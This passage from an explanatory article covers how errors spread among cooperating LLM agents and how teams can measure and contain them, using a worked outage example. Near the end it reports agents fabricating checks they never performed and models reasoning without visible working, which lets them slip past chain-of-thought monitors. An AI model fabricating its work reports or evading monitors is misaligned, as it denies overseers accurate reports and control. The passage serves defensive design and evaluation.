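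Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents do not reliably make such checks on their own. Becker and colleagues describe a test by Trivedi in which models reviewed an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps. The interpretation relied on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 stops updating last-access times by default. Most models confirmed the conclusion, although they had the knowledge to object. A reviewer should therefore have to open the source itself and check the premises as well as the conclusion.

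Outside checks also fail in several ways:

- A test may not cover the part of the claim that is wrong.
- The source may be wrong or out of date.
- The checker may misread the source in the same way as the original agent.
- A checker may flag claims that are true, and removing too many true claims can do more harm than leaving a few false ones in place.

A second source or a simple program is therefore a safer check than a copy of the agent that made the claim. In the outage, a program would not skip the line at the top of the log that gives the time zone, and it could use that line to convert every timestamp.

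### A layer that checks messages

Xie and colleagues combined outside checks with provenance, a record of where each claim came from and what it rests on. Their software sits between agents and intercepts each message before the recipient sees it. It works as follows:

1. **Split.** A language model breaks the message into claims small enough to check separately.
2. **Compare.** Another model compares each claim with the claims that the layer has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from them, rejects claims that contradict them, and marks the rest as uncertain.
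3. **Verify.** Depending on the mode, the layer looks for outside evidence on none of the uncertain claims, only those from influential agents such as coordinators, or all of them. If it does not verify a claim or can't settle it, it passes the claim on with a warning and does not count it as confirmed.
4. **Block or release.** If any claim fails, the layer returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of attempts, it removes the claims that still fail and sends the rest.

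The researchers tested the layer in three software frameworks by planting false claims. They stated some plainly and presented others as company policy or urgent security advice. The table shows averages across all these settings:

| Protection | Runs that kept the false claim out of the final result | Runs with a usable result free of the claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
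|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Layer, no uncertain claims verified | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Layer, influential agents' claims verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, all uncertain claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Xie and colleagues report preventing the final spread of the error in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for the weakest mode, and some settings had lower results. In the LangGraph framework, this mode succeeded in only 58% of runs when the false claim looked like company policy. Verifying every uncertain claim raised the average by five percentage points but used 2.7 times as many tokens, so it probably makes sense only where a mistake would be serious.

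Detecting an error does little if agents can carry on as before. When the researchers kept the layer's checks but stopped it from blocking messages, the layer kept the false claim out in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

When the system did not split messages into claims, its success rate fell to 40%. A rival system that judged whole messages kept the false claim out in 79% of runs, but only 11% of its runs produced a usable, error-free result, because it often stopped the work altogether.

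The layer may do less well against ordinary mistakes. Its verifier used a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a real organization may have no such reference. The layer could even make matters worse by confirming an error. If it had confirmed that the outage began at 13:05, it might have blocked the support agent's report of 14:07 as a contradiction.

### Why trust should depend on the source

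Anthropic argues that making agents more skeptical would help them reject false claims, such as those from a lying scout, but would also make them more likely to dismiss the only colleague with a decisive fact. Making them more open would have the opposite effects.

Anthropic observes that human institutions handle false beliefs by making trust conditional. Courts give less weight to witnesses with a stake in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Markets combine what many people know, and people who mislead others risk their reputation. In peer review, a critical reviewer can balance an author's claims. AI agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers their past errors.

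Becker and colleagues report results that at first seem to contradict this argument. They added one sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points with voting. When the passage was true, the warning changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. A little general skepticism therefore seems to do little harm to accuracy in some settings.

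But the agents in this experiment could often answer the questions without the passage, so doubting it did little harm. In a hidden profile, only one agent has a fact that the group needs to find the answer, so doubting that fact could do much more harm. The cooking game also showed that extra vigilance can hurt a team that has no problem to find. Anthropic's argument is probably right for work in which agents depend on each other's information.

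Agents should count the independent sources for a claim instead of the agents that repeat it. If four agents in the outage rely on the log agent's reading and the support agent relies on customers, the group has one source against another. The group should then look for more evidence instead of following the majority.

### The outage team, redesigned

These findings suggest a different way to organize the five agents. Nobody has tested the whole design, and the support for its parts varies:

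| Design choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| All agents know the goal, who has which source, and that every time needs a time zone | Mostly analogy with human teams, though HiddenBench agents did better when told that their facts differed |
| Each agent reports the first sign of trouble in its own source before reading other reports | Evidence from agents, but mostly from tests in which all of them answered the same question |
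| Each agent then gives one fact that counts against the leading explanation | Evidence from HiddenBench, where this was part of a larger protocol |
| Any agent can put a claim on hold by citing a source, whatever its role | Analogy with aircraft crews and courts |
| The coordinator's notes go through a check before others read them | Evidence from planted errors, which spread much further from a hub than from a worker |
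| A claim that fails a check leaves the notes and goes back to its author with the evidence | Evidence from the message layer |
| Agents have no general instruction to look for a teammate to blame | Evidence from one cooking game |

The agents should not settle the start time by a vote, because they have read different sources and only some of those sources are relevant to it. Each agent has the final word on what its source literally contains, such as "the first error is marked 13:05", but not on what that means. If two reports conflict, the claim stays on hold until someone has checked it, and neither the coordinator nor a majority can simply choose one of the reports.

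Checking everything would be slow, so a check is mandatory only when two sources disagree, when a claim would rule out a possible cause, or when someone is about to change the live system. These rules come from reasoning about which mistakes would do serious harm. The closest evidence comes from the message layer's middle mode, which verified uncertain claims only if they came from influential agents and did nearly as well as verifying all of them.

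Suppose the log agent makes the same mistake as before and reports a start time of 13:05. The conflict with the support agent's 14:07 triggers a check, and a program reads the top of the log and finds that the times are in UTC. The claim goes back to the log agent, and the notes give the start time as 14:05. Without a support agent, the reports might not conflict, but the deployment agent would still need the start time checked before it could rule out the payment settings.

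The corrected time suggests that the payment settings caused the outage, but timing alone doesn't prove it. The backup seemed just as likely a cause when the team believed the outage had begun at 13:05. Before the coordinator names a cause in its report, the team should restore the old settings on one server and see whether the checkout works there.

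## How to measure divergence, deference and correction in a running system

Measuring divergence, deference and correction separately helps an organization tell whether changes to its agent team work and what causes the remaining errors. Agents may produce a wrong final report because they misread their sources, copied a colleague's mistake or failed to correct it. Each problem needs a different remedy, but a count of wrong reports doesn't distinguish between them.

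### Divergence

Divergence is the degree to which agents hold different beliefs about the same question at the same time. The simplest measure is pairwise disagreement:

*D* = pairs of agents that give different answers / all pairs of agents

Another is entropy, which measures how evenly the agents spread across the possible answers:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of agents that give answer *k*. Both measures are zero when all agents agree.

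Suppose the five agents in the outage each say privately what they think caused it. Two blame the backup, two blame the payment settings and one blames a faulty server. Eight of the ten pairs disagree, so *D* is 0.8, and *H* is 1.52 bits. After a discussion, four blame the backup and one blames the payment settings. *D* falls to 0.4 and *H* to 0.72 bits.

The agents have converged on the wrong cause, but both numbers would be the same if four of them had settled on the payment settings. Low divergence is therefore not enough to tell knowledge from false consensus, which takes a known answer or an outside check.

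Comparing divergence before and after discussion is still useful. If the agents agreed before reading any messages, they did not copy each other, although copies of one model may have made the same mistake. Both measures need a rule for which answers count as the same. Without one, start times of 14:05 and 14:07 would count as a disagreement.

### Deference

Deference can do harm or good, so it needs two measures:

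harmful deference = questions answered correctly alone but wrongly after a wrong message / questions answered correctly alone that came with a wrong message

helpful deference = questions answered wrongly alone but correctly after a correct message / questions answered wrongly alone that came with a correct message

If agents receive wrong messages on 100 questions they answer correctly alone, and get 20 of them wrong, harmful deference is 20%. If they receive correct messages on 50 questions they get wrong alone, and get 30 of them right, helpful deference is 60%. The messages produce a net gain of ten correct answers, but at the same rates they would produce a net loss if correct messages were rare enough.

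The choice of denominator affects what a rate measures. Gong and colleagues' override rate, for example, is not a rate of harmful deference, because its denominator includes questions where the message was right.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that the measured rate of helpful deference depends on which cases are in the denominator. Five agents running on GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: without any messages, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. In 1,811 cases, an agent was wrong at first and kept its answer when it reconsidered without messages. In 891 of these (49%), no other agent had the right answer. Including those cases in the denominator would make the agents look stubborn when they had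 no correct answer to adopt.

The same study tested a method that discouraged agents from adopting others' answers, whether right or wrong. The method reduced both harmful and helpful deference, and accuracy did not detectably improve. Measuring only harmful deference would have made the method look successful.

### Correction and coverage

The correction rate is the share of adopted false claims that a group withdraws before it acts on them:

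correction rate = false claims withdrawn in time / false claims that at least one agent adopted

A withdrawal should count only if the group also withdraws or rechecks the conclusions that rest on the claim.

Time to correction is the number of rounds or minutes from a claim's first adoption to its withdrawal. Claims that the group never corrects have to stay in the calculation. Suppose a group corrects six of 11 false claims, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 8 rounds. The median for those six is two rounds, but the median for all 11 is eight, because five claims never get corrected. A group can also raise its correction rate by withdrawing claims indiscriminately, so it should also report the share of true claims it withdrew.

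Coverage is the average probability that an agent has adopted a particular false claim. It measures how far the claim spread before the group corrected it. Tracking coverage of the 13:05 start after each round would show whether the claim stayed with the log agent or reached the whole team.

A low correction rate doesn't show why correction failed. For each of 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) records whether evidence against the error appeared before the failure became visible, whether an agent acted on that evidence, whether anyone flagged a problem, and whether the response removed the error. In the outage, the process stopped after the first step because the support agent had evidence against the start time but didn't act on it. Missing information caused fewer than half of the faults in the study. In 42% of cases, an agent had adequate information but made a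 wrong decision, and in 26% it fabricated something, such as a check it had never performed.

### Recording private answers

All these measures depend on knowing what each agent believes. The simplest way to find out is to ask each agent before it receives any messages and again after each round, in a separate call whose answer the other agents never see. If the question and answer also stay out of the agent's own later context, they can't affect the discussion.

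Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found that public messages are a poor substitute for such private answers. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, while one or three of them kept asserting a false answer. When three did so, the others gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In one discussion about a painter's birthplace, an agent had privately accepted the false answer, Orchies, but in the chat it only asked why so many others had come across Amsterdam, the right answer.

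An agent might give the false answer in private only because it is summarizing the discussion. To test this, Huang and colleagues went back to the end of each discussion and asked agents explicitly for their own view. Agents kept 86% of their false answers, so most were not just summaries. The timing of the question doesn't explain the gap between private and public answers either, because in 88% of the turns followed by a false private answer, the agent had already given that answer before the round began.

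Agents can also underestimate how much private disagreement there is in their group. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, 80% of the agents privately opposed a policy. After a discussion in which many went along with it, agents running on Kimi K2.7 underestimated the opposition by 38 percentage points, and agents running on GPT-4o mini by 14 points. It is therefore worth asking agents both what they think and what they believe the group thinks.

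Teams should start recording early, because in the agent discussions Huang and colleagues studied, about 80% of the eventual adoption of a falsehood had happened by the fourth round. Those agents faced other agents that never stopped repeating the falsehood, so an honest mistake may spread more slowly.

### Rerunning a sample with messages hidden

A team can test whether a message changed an agent's answer by hiding the message from the agent, as Gong and colleagues did in their experiments. The team saves the agent's context, removes the message and reruns the agent in a copy of the system that has no access to live tools.

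In Hao and colleagues' study, agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered without messages and 47% when they saw the other agents' answers. Counting every change in the second condition as influence from other agents would greatly overstate that influence. Only 39% of those changes were cases where the agent kept its answer without messages but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it.

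There were 960 such switches:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 349 |
| From right to wrong | 295 |
| From one wrong answer to another | 316 |

Reading each other's answers and reasoning did not make the agents' majority vote more accurate. The vote was right on 77.35% of all questions, the same as when agents reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, the messages corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others.

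A single rerun isn't enough, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. On a second set of questions, GPT-4o was called three times with the same prompt, and 22% of the pairs of answers differed. The wording of the control prompt also matters, since GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told simply to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider. The two versions of a rerun should therefore differ only in the message, and each should be run several times. The baseline should also be measured separately for each model, because without any messages DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

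In the outage, a team could run the deployment agent ten times with the full incident notes and ten times with the start-time line removed. If the agent rules out the payment settings nine times with the line and once without it, its conclusion almost certainly depends on that line, even if the agent never mentions 13:05.

### Planting known errors

Real errors are rare and often go unnoticed, so a team can plant errors in a test copy of its system. The team then knows which claims are false, and no mistake can reach a customer. The copy needs its own shared memory so that a planted claim can't end up in the real one.

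Planted errors should look like ordinary ones. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers intercepted an agent's request to a tool and replaced one detail with a wrong but valid one, such as changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The agent could notice the error only from the tool's reply. The instructions in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) call for a minimal, fluent edit that leaves unrelated content alone. In the outage, a suitable edit would remove the time zone from the log agent's message.

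An agent can reject a planted error only if it has evidence against the error. *SSCBench* (2026) therefore checks whether such evidence arrived before the agent first relied on the error. If it didn't, the agent's adoption of the error shows that the system failed to deliver the evidence in time, not that the agent ignored it.

The scoring itself can be wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test in which three agents planned a trip and researchers gave some of them wrong details. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge model counted the mistake against the agent that reported it. In the runs meant to contain no errors, some agents still had the wrong airport in their history. People should therefore read a sample of the scored runs, including those without planted errors.

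Testers should plant errors at different points in the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends introducing faults at handoffs and in retrieval, memory and tools, then measuring whether the system contains, amplifies or recovers from them. Testing each agent alone would miss failures that arise only when agents interact.

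#### How many trials are needed

Suppose a team plants 200 errors and its agents adopt 22 of them, or 11%. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson formula, a standard method for estimating a share, gives the range as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.11, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 16%.

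The team then adds a check that it hopes will reduce adoption to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly this many trials for each version of the system:

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.11 and *p*₂ = 0.05, this is 7.84 × 0.1454 / 0.0036, or about 317 trials per version. With 200 trials per version, the chance of detecting the improvement is about 60%.

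Even with unlimited trials of the new version alone, the chance of detection would stay just below 80% because of the uncertainty in the original 200 trials. Planting the same errors in both versions is more efficient. If the new check prevents some adoptions and causes no new ones, about 130 matched pairs could be enough.

These figures assume the trials are independent. If the team writes 20 different errors and plants each one ten times, the results for each error will tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.3 between trials of the same error, the 200 trials carry about as much information as 54 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). Writing more errors is usually better than repeating the same ones.

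### What a belief log would record

Tests on a sample show how often errors spread. To explain a particular failure in the live system, a team also needs records of what each agent concluded and why.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents store each belief with five pieces of information. The deployment agent's belief about the start time might look like this:

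| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How strongly the agent holds the belief | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | How unsure that estimate is | Low |
| Evidence trace | What the belief rests on | Incident notes, which cite the log agent |
| Source reliability | How far to trust the source | Not yet tested |
| Vulnerability | How susceptible the belief is to manipulation | Low |

Before a belief changes, a "cognitive firewall" compares the evidence for the change with signs of manipulation. It limits or rejects the change if the evidence is weak and the message exploits a vulnerability, for example by appealing to the listener's self-image. A second mechanism gives agreement within the group less weight when the sources aren't independent, the evidence is weak, the agents may be coordinating, or the agreement comes from only one part of the group.

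In a test with 1,013 deceptive cases that combined images and text, a judge model rated 68% of a model's direct responses as unsafe. With a prototype of the system, the rate fell to 8%, and the prototype wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 cases of attacks through tools and memory, it reduced how often an attacker's tool was selected from 6.5% to zero. These tests measure how well the system handles manipulation, not how well it handles honest mistakes. The firewall would probably accept 13:05, because the claim came from a colleague with access to the log and nothing about it looked manipulative. The evidence trace would still help someone later find every conclusion that relied on the claim.

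Reid and colleagues recommend a simpler record, in which each agent logs what it received and what it inferred from that. They also recommend structured handoffs, where agents fill in a form instead of writing free text. A form with a required time zone field would have made the log agent either look for the time zone or leave a visible gap, though the agent could still have entered the wrong one.

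### Two attempts to measure shared understanding

Agents can agree on the facts and still misunderstand the task or each other. Two studies from 2025 tried to measure this more directly.

#### The Alignment Factor

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication to Completion*, simulated software teams of 5 to 17 agents for whom communication takes time. An email has a delay of nine minutes, for example, and a meeting takes 30. Each agent has an Alignment Factor (AF) for each of its tasks, a score between 0.01 and 1 that represents how well it understands the task. The score starts at 0.3 and changes when the agent receives information:

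new AF = min(1, old AF + Δ)

The simulator sets Δ between 0 and 0.5, depending on whether the information is relevant, can be acted on and fills a gap in the agent's knowledge. An agent's progress is the number of hours it works multiplied by its AF. With an AF of 0.3, four hours of work produce 1.2 hours of progress. If the agent first spends half an hour in a meeting that raises its AF to 0.5, the remaining 3.5 hours produce 1.75, so the meeting is worthwhile.

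Agents with higher AF scores did not always finish faster. On the complex task, agents that considered whether communicating was worthwhile finished in 24.75 hours with an average AF of 0.55, while agents that communicated freely had an AF of 0.65 but took 28 hours. The extra understanding apparently took more time to gain than it saved.

The AF is hard to use outside the simulation because the simulator calculates it from the correct information about the task, which a real team doesn't have. It also can't fall, so a misleading message would at worst leave it unchanged. The simulation multiplies work by the AF, so a link between understanding and progress is an assumption of the model rather than a finding. Unlike the similarity scores that researchers calculate for human teams, the AF doesn't compare one agent's understanding with another's.

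#### Detecting gaps between teammates

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) tested whether language models can infer each teammate's beliefs from a conversation. The test used six recorded dialogues between two people, one searching a building and the other giving directions from an incomplete map. After each of 1,142 utterances, a model recorded each person's beliefs, goals and commitments. People who could also watch video of the search produced a reference version of these records.

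A judge model then counted four kinds of discrepancy:

- **Belief contradictions**, where the two teammates hold opposing beliefs about the same thing
- **False beliefs**, where a recorded belief conflicts with the reference
- **Unsupported beliefs**, which the reference neither confirms nor contradicts
- **Omissions**, where the record leaves out something in the reference

The score for a dialogue is the number of discrepancies per utterance, with an optional weight for each kind. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then rescaled the scores so that the best result in the study was 1 and the worst was 0. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean the record was accurate. The model o3-mini scored 1 on a dialogue with 120 discrepancies in 147 utterances.

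Across the six dialogues, o3-mini and Gemma each had about 1.1 discrepancies per utterance, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 3.0. People working from the transcript alone had 1.4, so the task is hard for people too. But each model judged its own records, and Claude judged the people's. In a manual check of one dialogue, 73% to 88% of the discrepancies models found in their own records were real, compared with 52% of those Claude found in the people's records. The check didn't measure how many discrepancies the judges missed.

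These models are old by late 2026 standards, and current ones may do much better. Instead of inferring beliefs from conversation, a team of AI agents can more easily ask each agent privately what it believes and what it thinks its colleagues believe, then compare the answers. The comparison would clearly show a gap if, for example, the coordinator expects the support agent to agree on 13:05 but the support agent privately answers 14:07.

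### What these measures can miss

An agent's stated belief may differ from the premise it acts on. The deployment agent might answer "14:05" when asked for the start time but still follow a plan it made when it believed the start time was 13:05. Comparing its answers with its actions can reveal this, as can rerunning it without the false claim. The wording of a question can affect the answer, so private answers are only indirect evidence of what an agent believes.

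Automatic scoring adds further errors. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, a program that looked for keywords counted 58% of agents as conforming, while human readers counted 70%. Huang and colleagues had a second judge model relabel 200 private answers, and after weighting, the two judges agreed on 87.5%. That is enough to detect a large difference but not a change of a few percentage points.

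A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may share their errors, as copies of one model often do. If the agents overlook a difference in time zones and the monitor does too, it will report no error. Teams can estimate how often the monitor misses such errors by testing it on mistakes the agents have actually made rather than on planted ones, which may be easier to notice.

Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. Language models now commonly review other models' actions, written reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such review possible are weakening.

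One of them is the need to write reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without visible working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models and some changes in architecture, so it will probably keep growing.

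A person needs only a few seconds to work out that a change at 14:00 can't have caused a failure at 13:05. A current model could easily make the same inference without writing it down, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning could miss it. Hidden-message tests and planted errors are less affected by this problem because they compare what agents do with and without a claim.

No measure is reliable enough to use alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend checking whether several kinds of evidence agree and testing in stages, starting where a failure can do little harm. Teams should also repeat the tests whenever they change the model, the instructions or which agents read each other's output.

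### When to check, pause or ask a person

A monitor's warning is usually a reason to check a claim, not delete it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claims are false, and a monitor flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It will flag 18 false claims and 49 true ones, so only 27% of its warnings will be correct.

The responses in this table combine recommendations by Reid and colleagues with rules that follow from the measures above. Nobody has tested them as a set.

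| Signal | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A handoff has an empty field or an implausible value | Check: return it to the sender | Reid and colleagues |
| A new file or claim in shared memory has no source | Check: find its origin before anyone uses it | Reid and colleagues |
| Two sources conflict, or one source supports a claim that would rule out an option | Check: open the original source | Outage example |
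| Divergence falls sharply without new evidence, or private and public answers differ | Check: ask each agent for its evidence | Private answers |
| An action in progress relies on a withdrawn claim | Pause: return to the last reliable state | Correction measures; Reid and colleagues recommend the ability to roll back |
| Agents adopt more planted errors than the team's limit allows | Pause: stop the rollout of the new version | Planted errors |
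| Reviewers have more work than they can handle | Pause: stop low-priority agents, slow the rest or add reviewers | Reid and colleagues |
| An action is irreversible, new, high-impact or affects people outside the organization, or confidence is low | Human review | Reid and colleagues |

The evidence doesn't support universal thresholds. A team can set its own by measuring normal operation and estimating how much harm a missed error would do. An 11% adoption rate might be acceptable for a tool that suggests restaurants but not for one that changes payment settings.

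Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, point out that people and agents can have access to the same information but lack a shared basis for action, because a stored plan can stay the same while the situation changes. They suggest checkpoints at key moments in the work. In the outage, one checkpoint would come just before an agent disables the backup, when the coordinator should confirm that the reasons for disabling it still hold.

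Human review works only if reviewers can keep up. If agents send 60 decisions an hour to someone who can examine 20 properly, the reviewer has to let the queue grow or approve decisions without properly examining them. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's load and tracking how long decisions wait in the queue, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agents. Reviewers also need the authority to stop agents and reverse their actions.

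Organizations can test reviewers the same way they test agents, by adding known errors to the decisions they review and counting how many they catch. For past decisions where the right answer is uncertain, Reid and colleagues suggest having someone re-examine them with plenty of time, then comparing the result with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 errors on a quiet day and 9 of 20 on a busy one, the organization should reduce their workload before relying on their approval.
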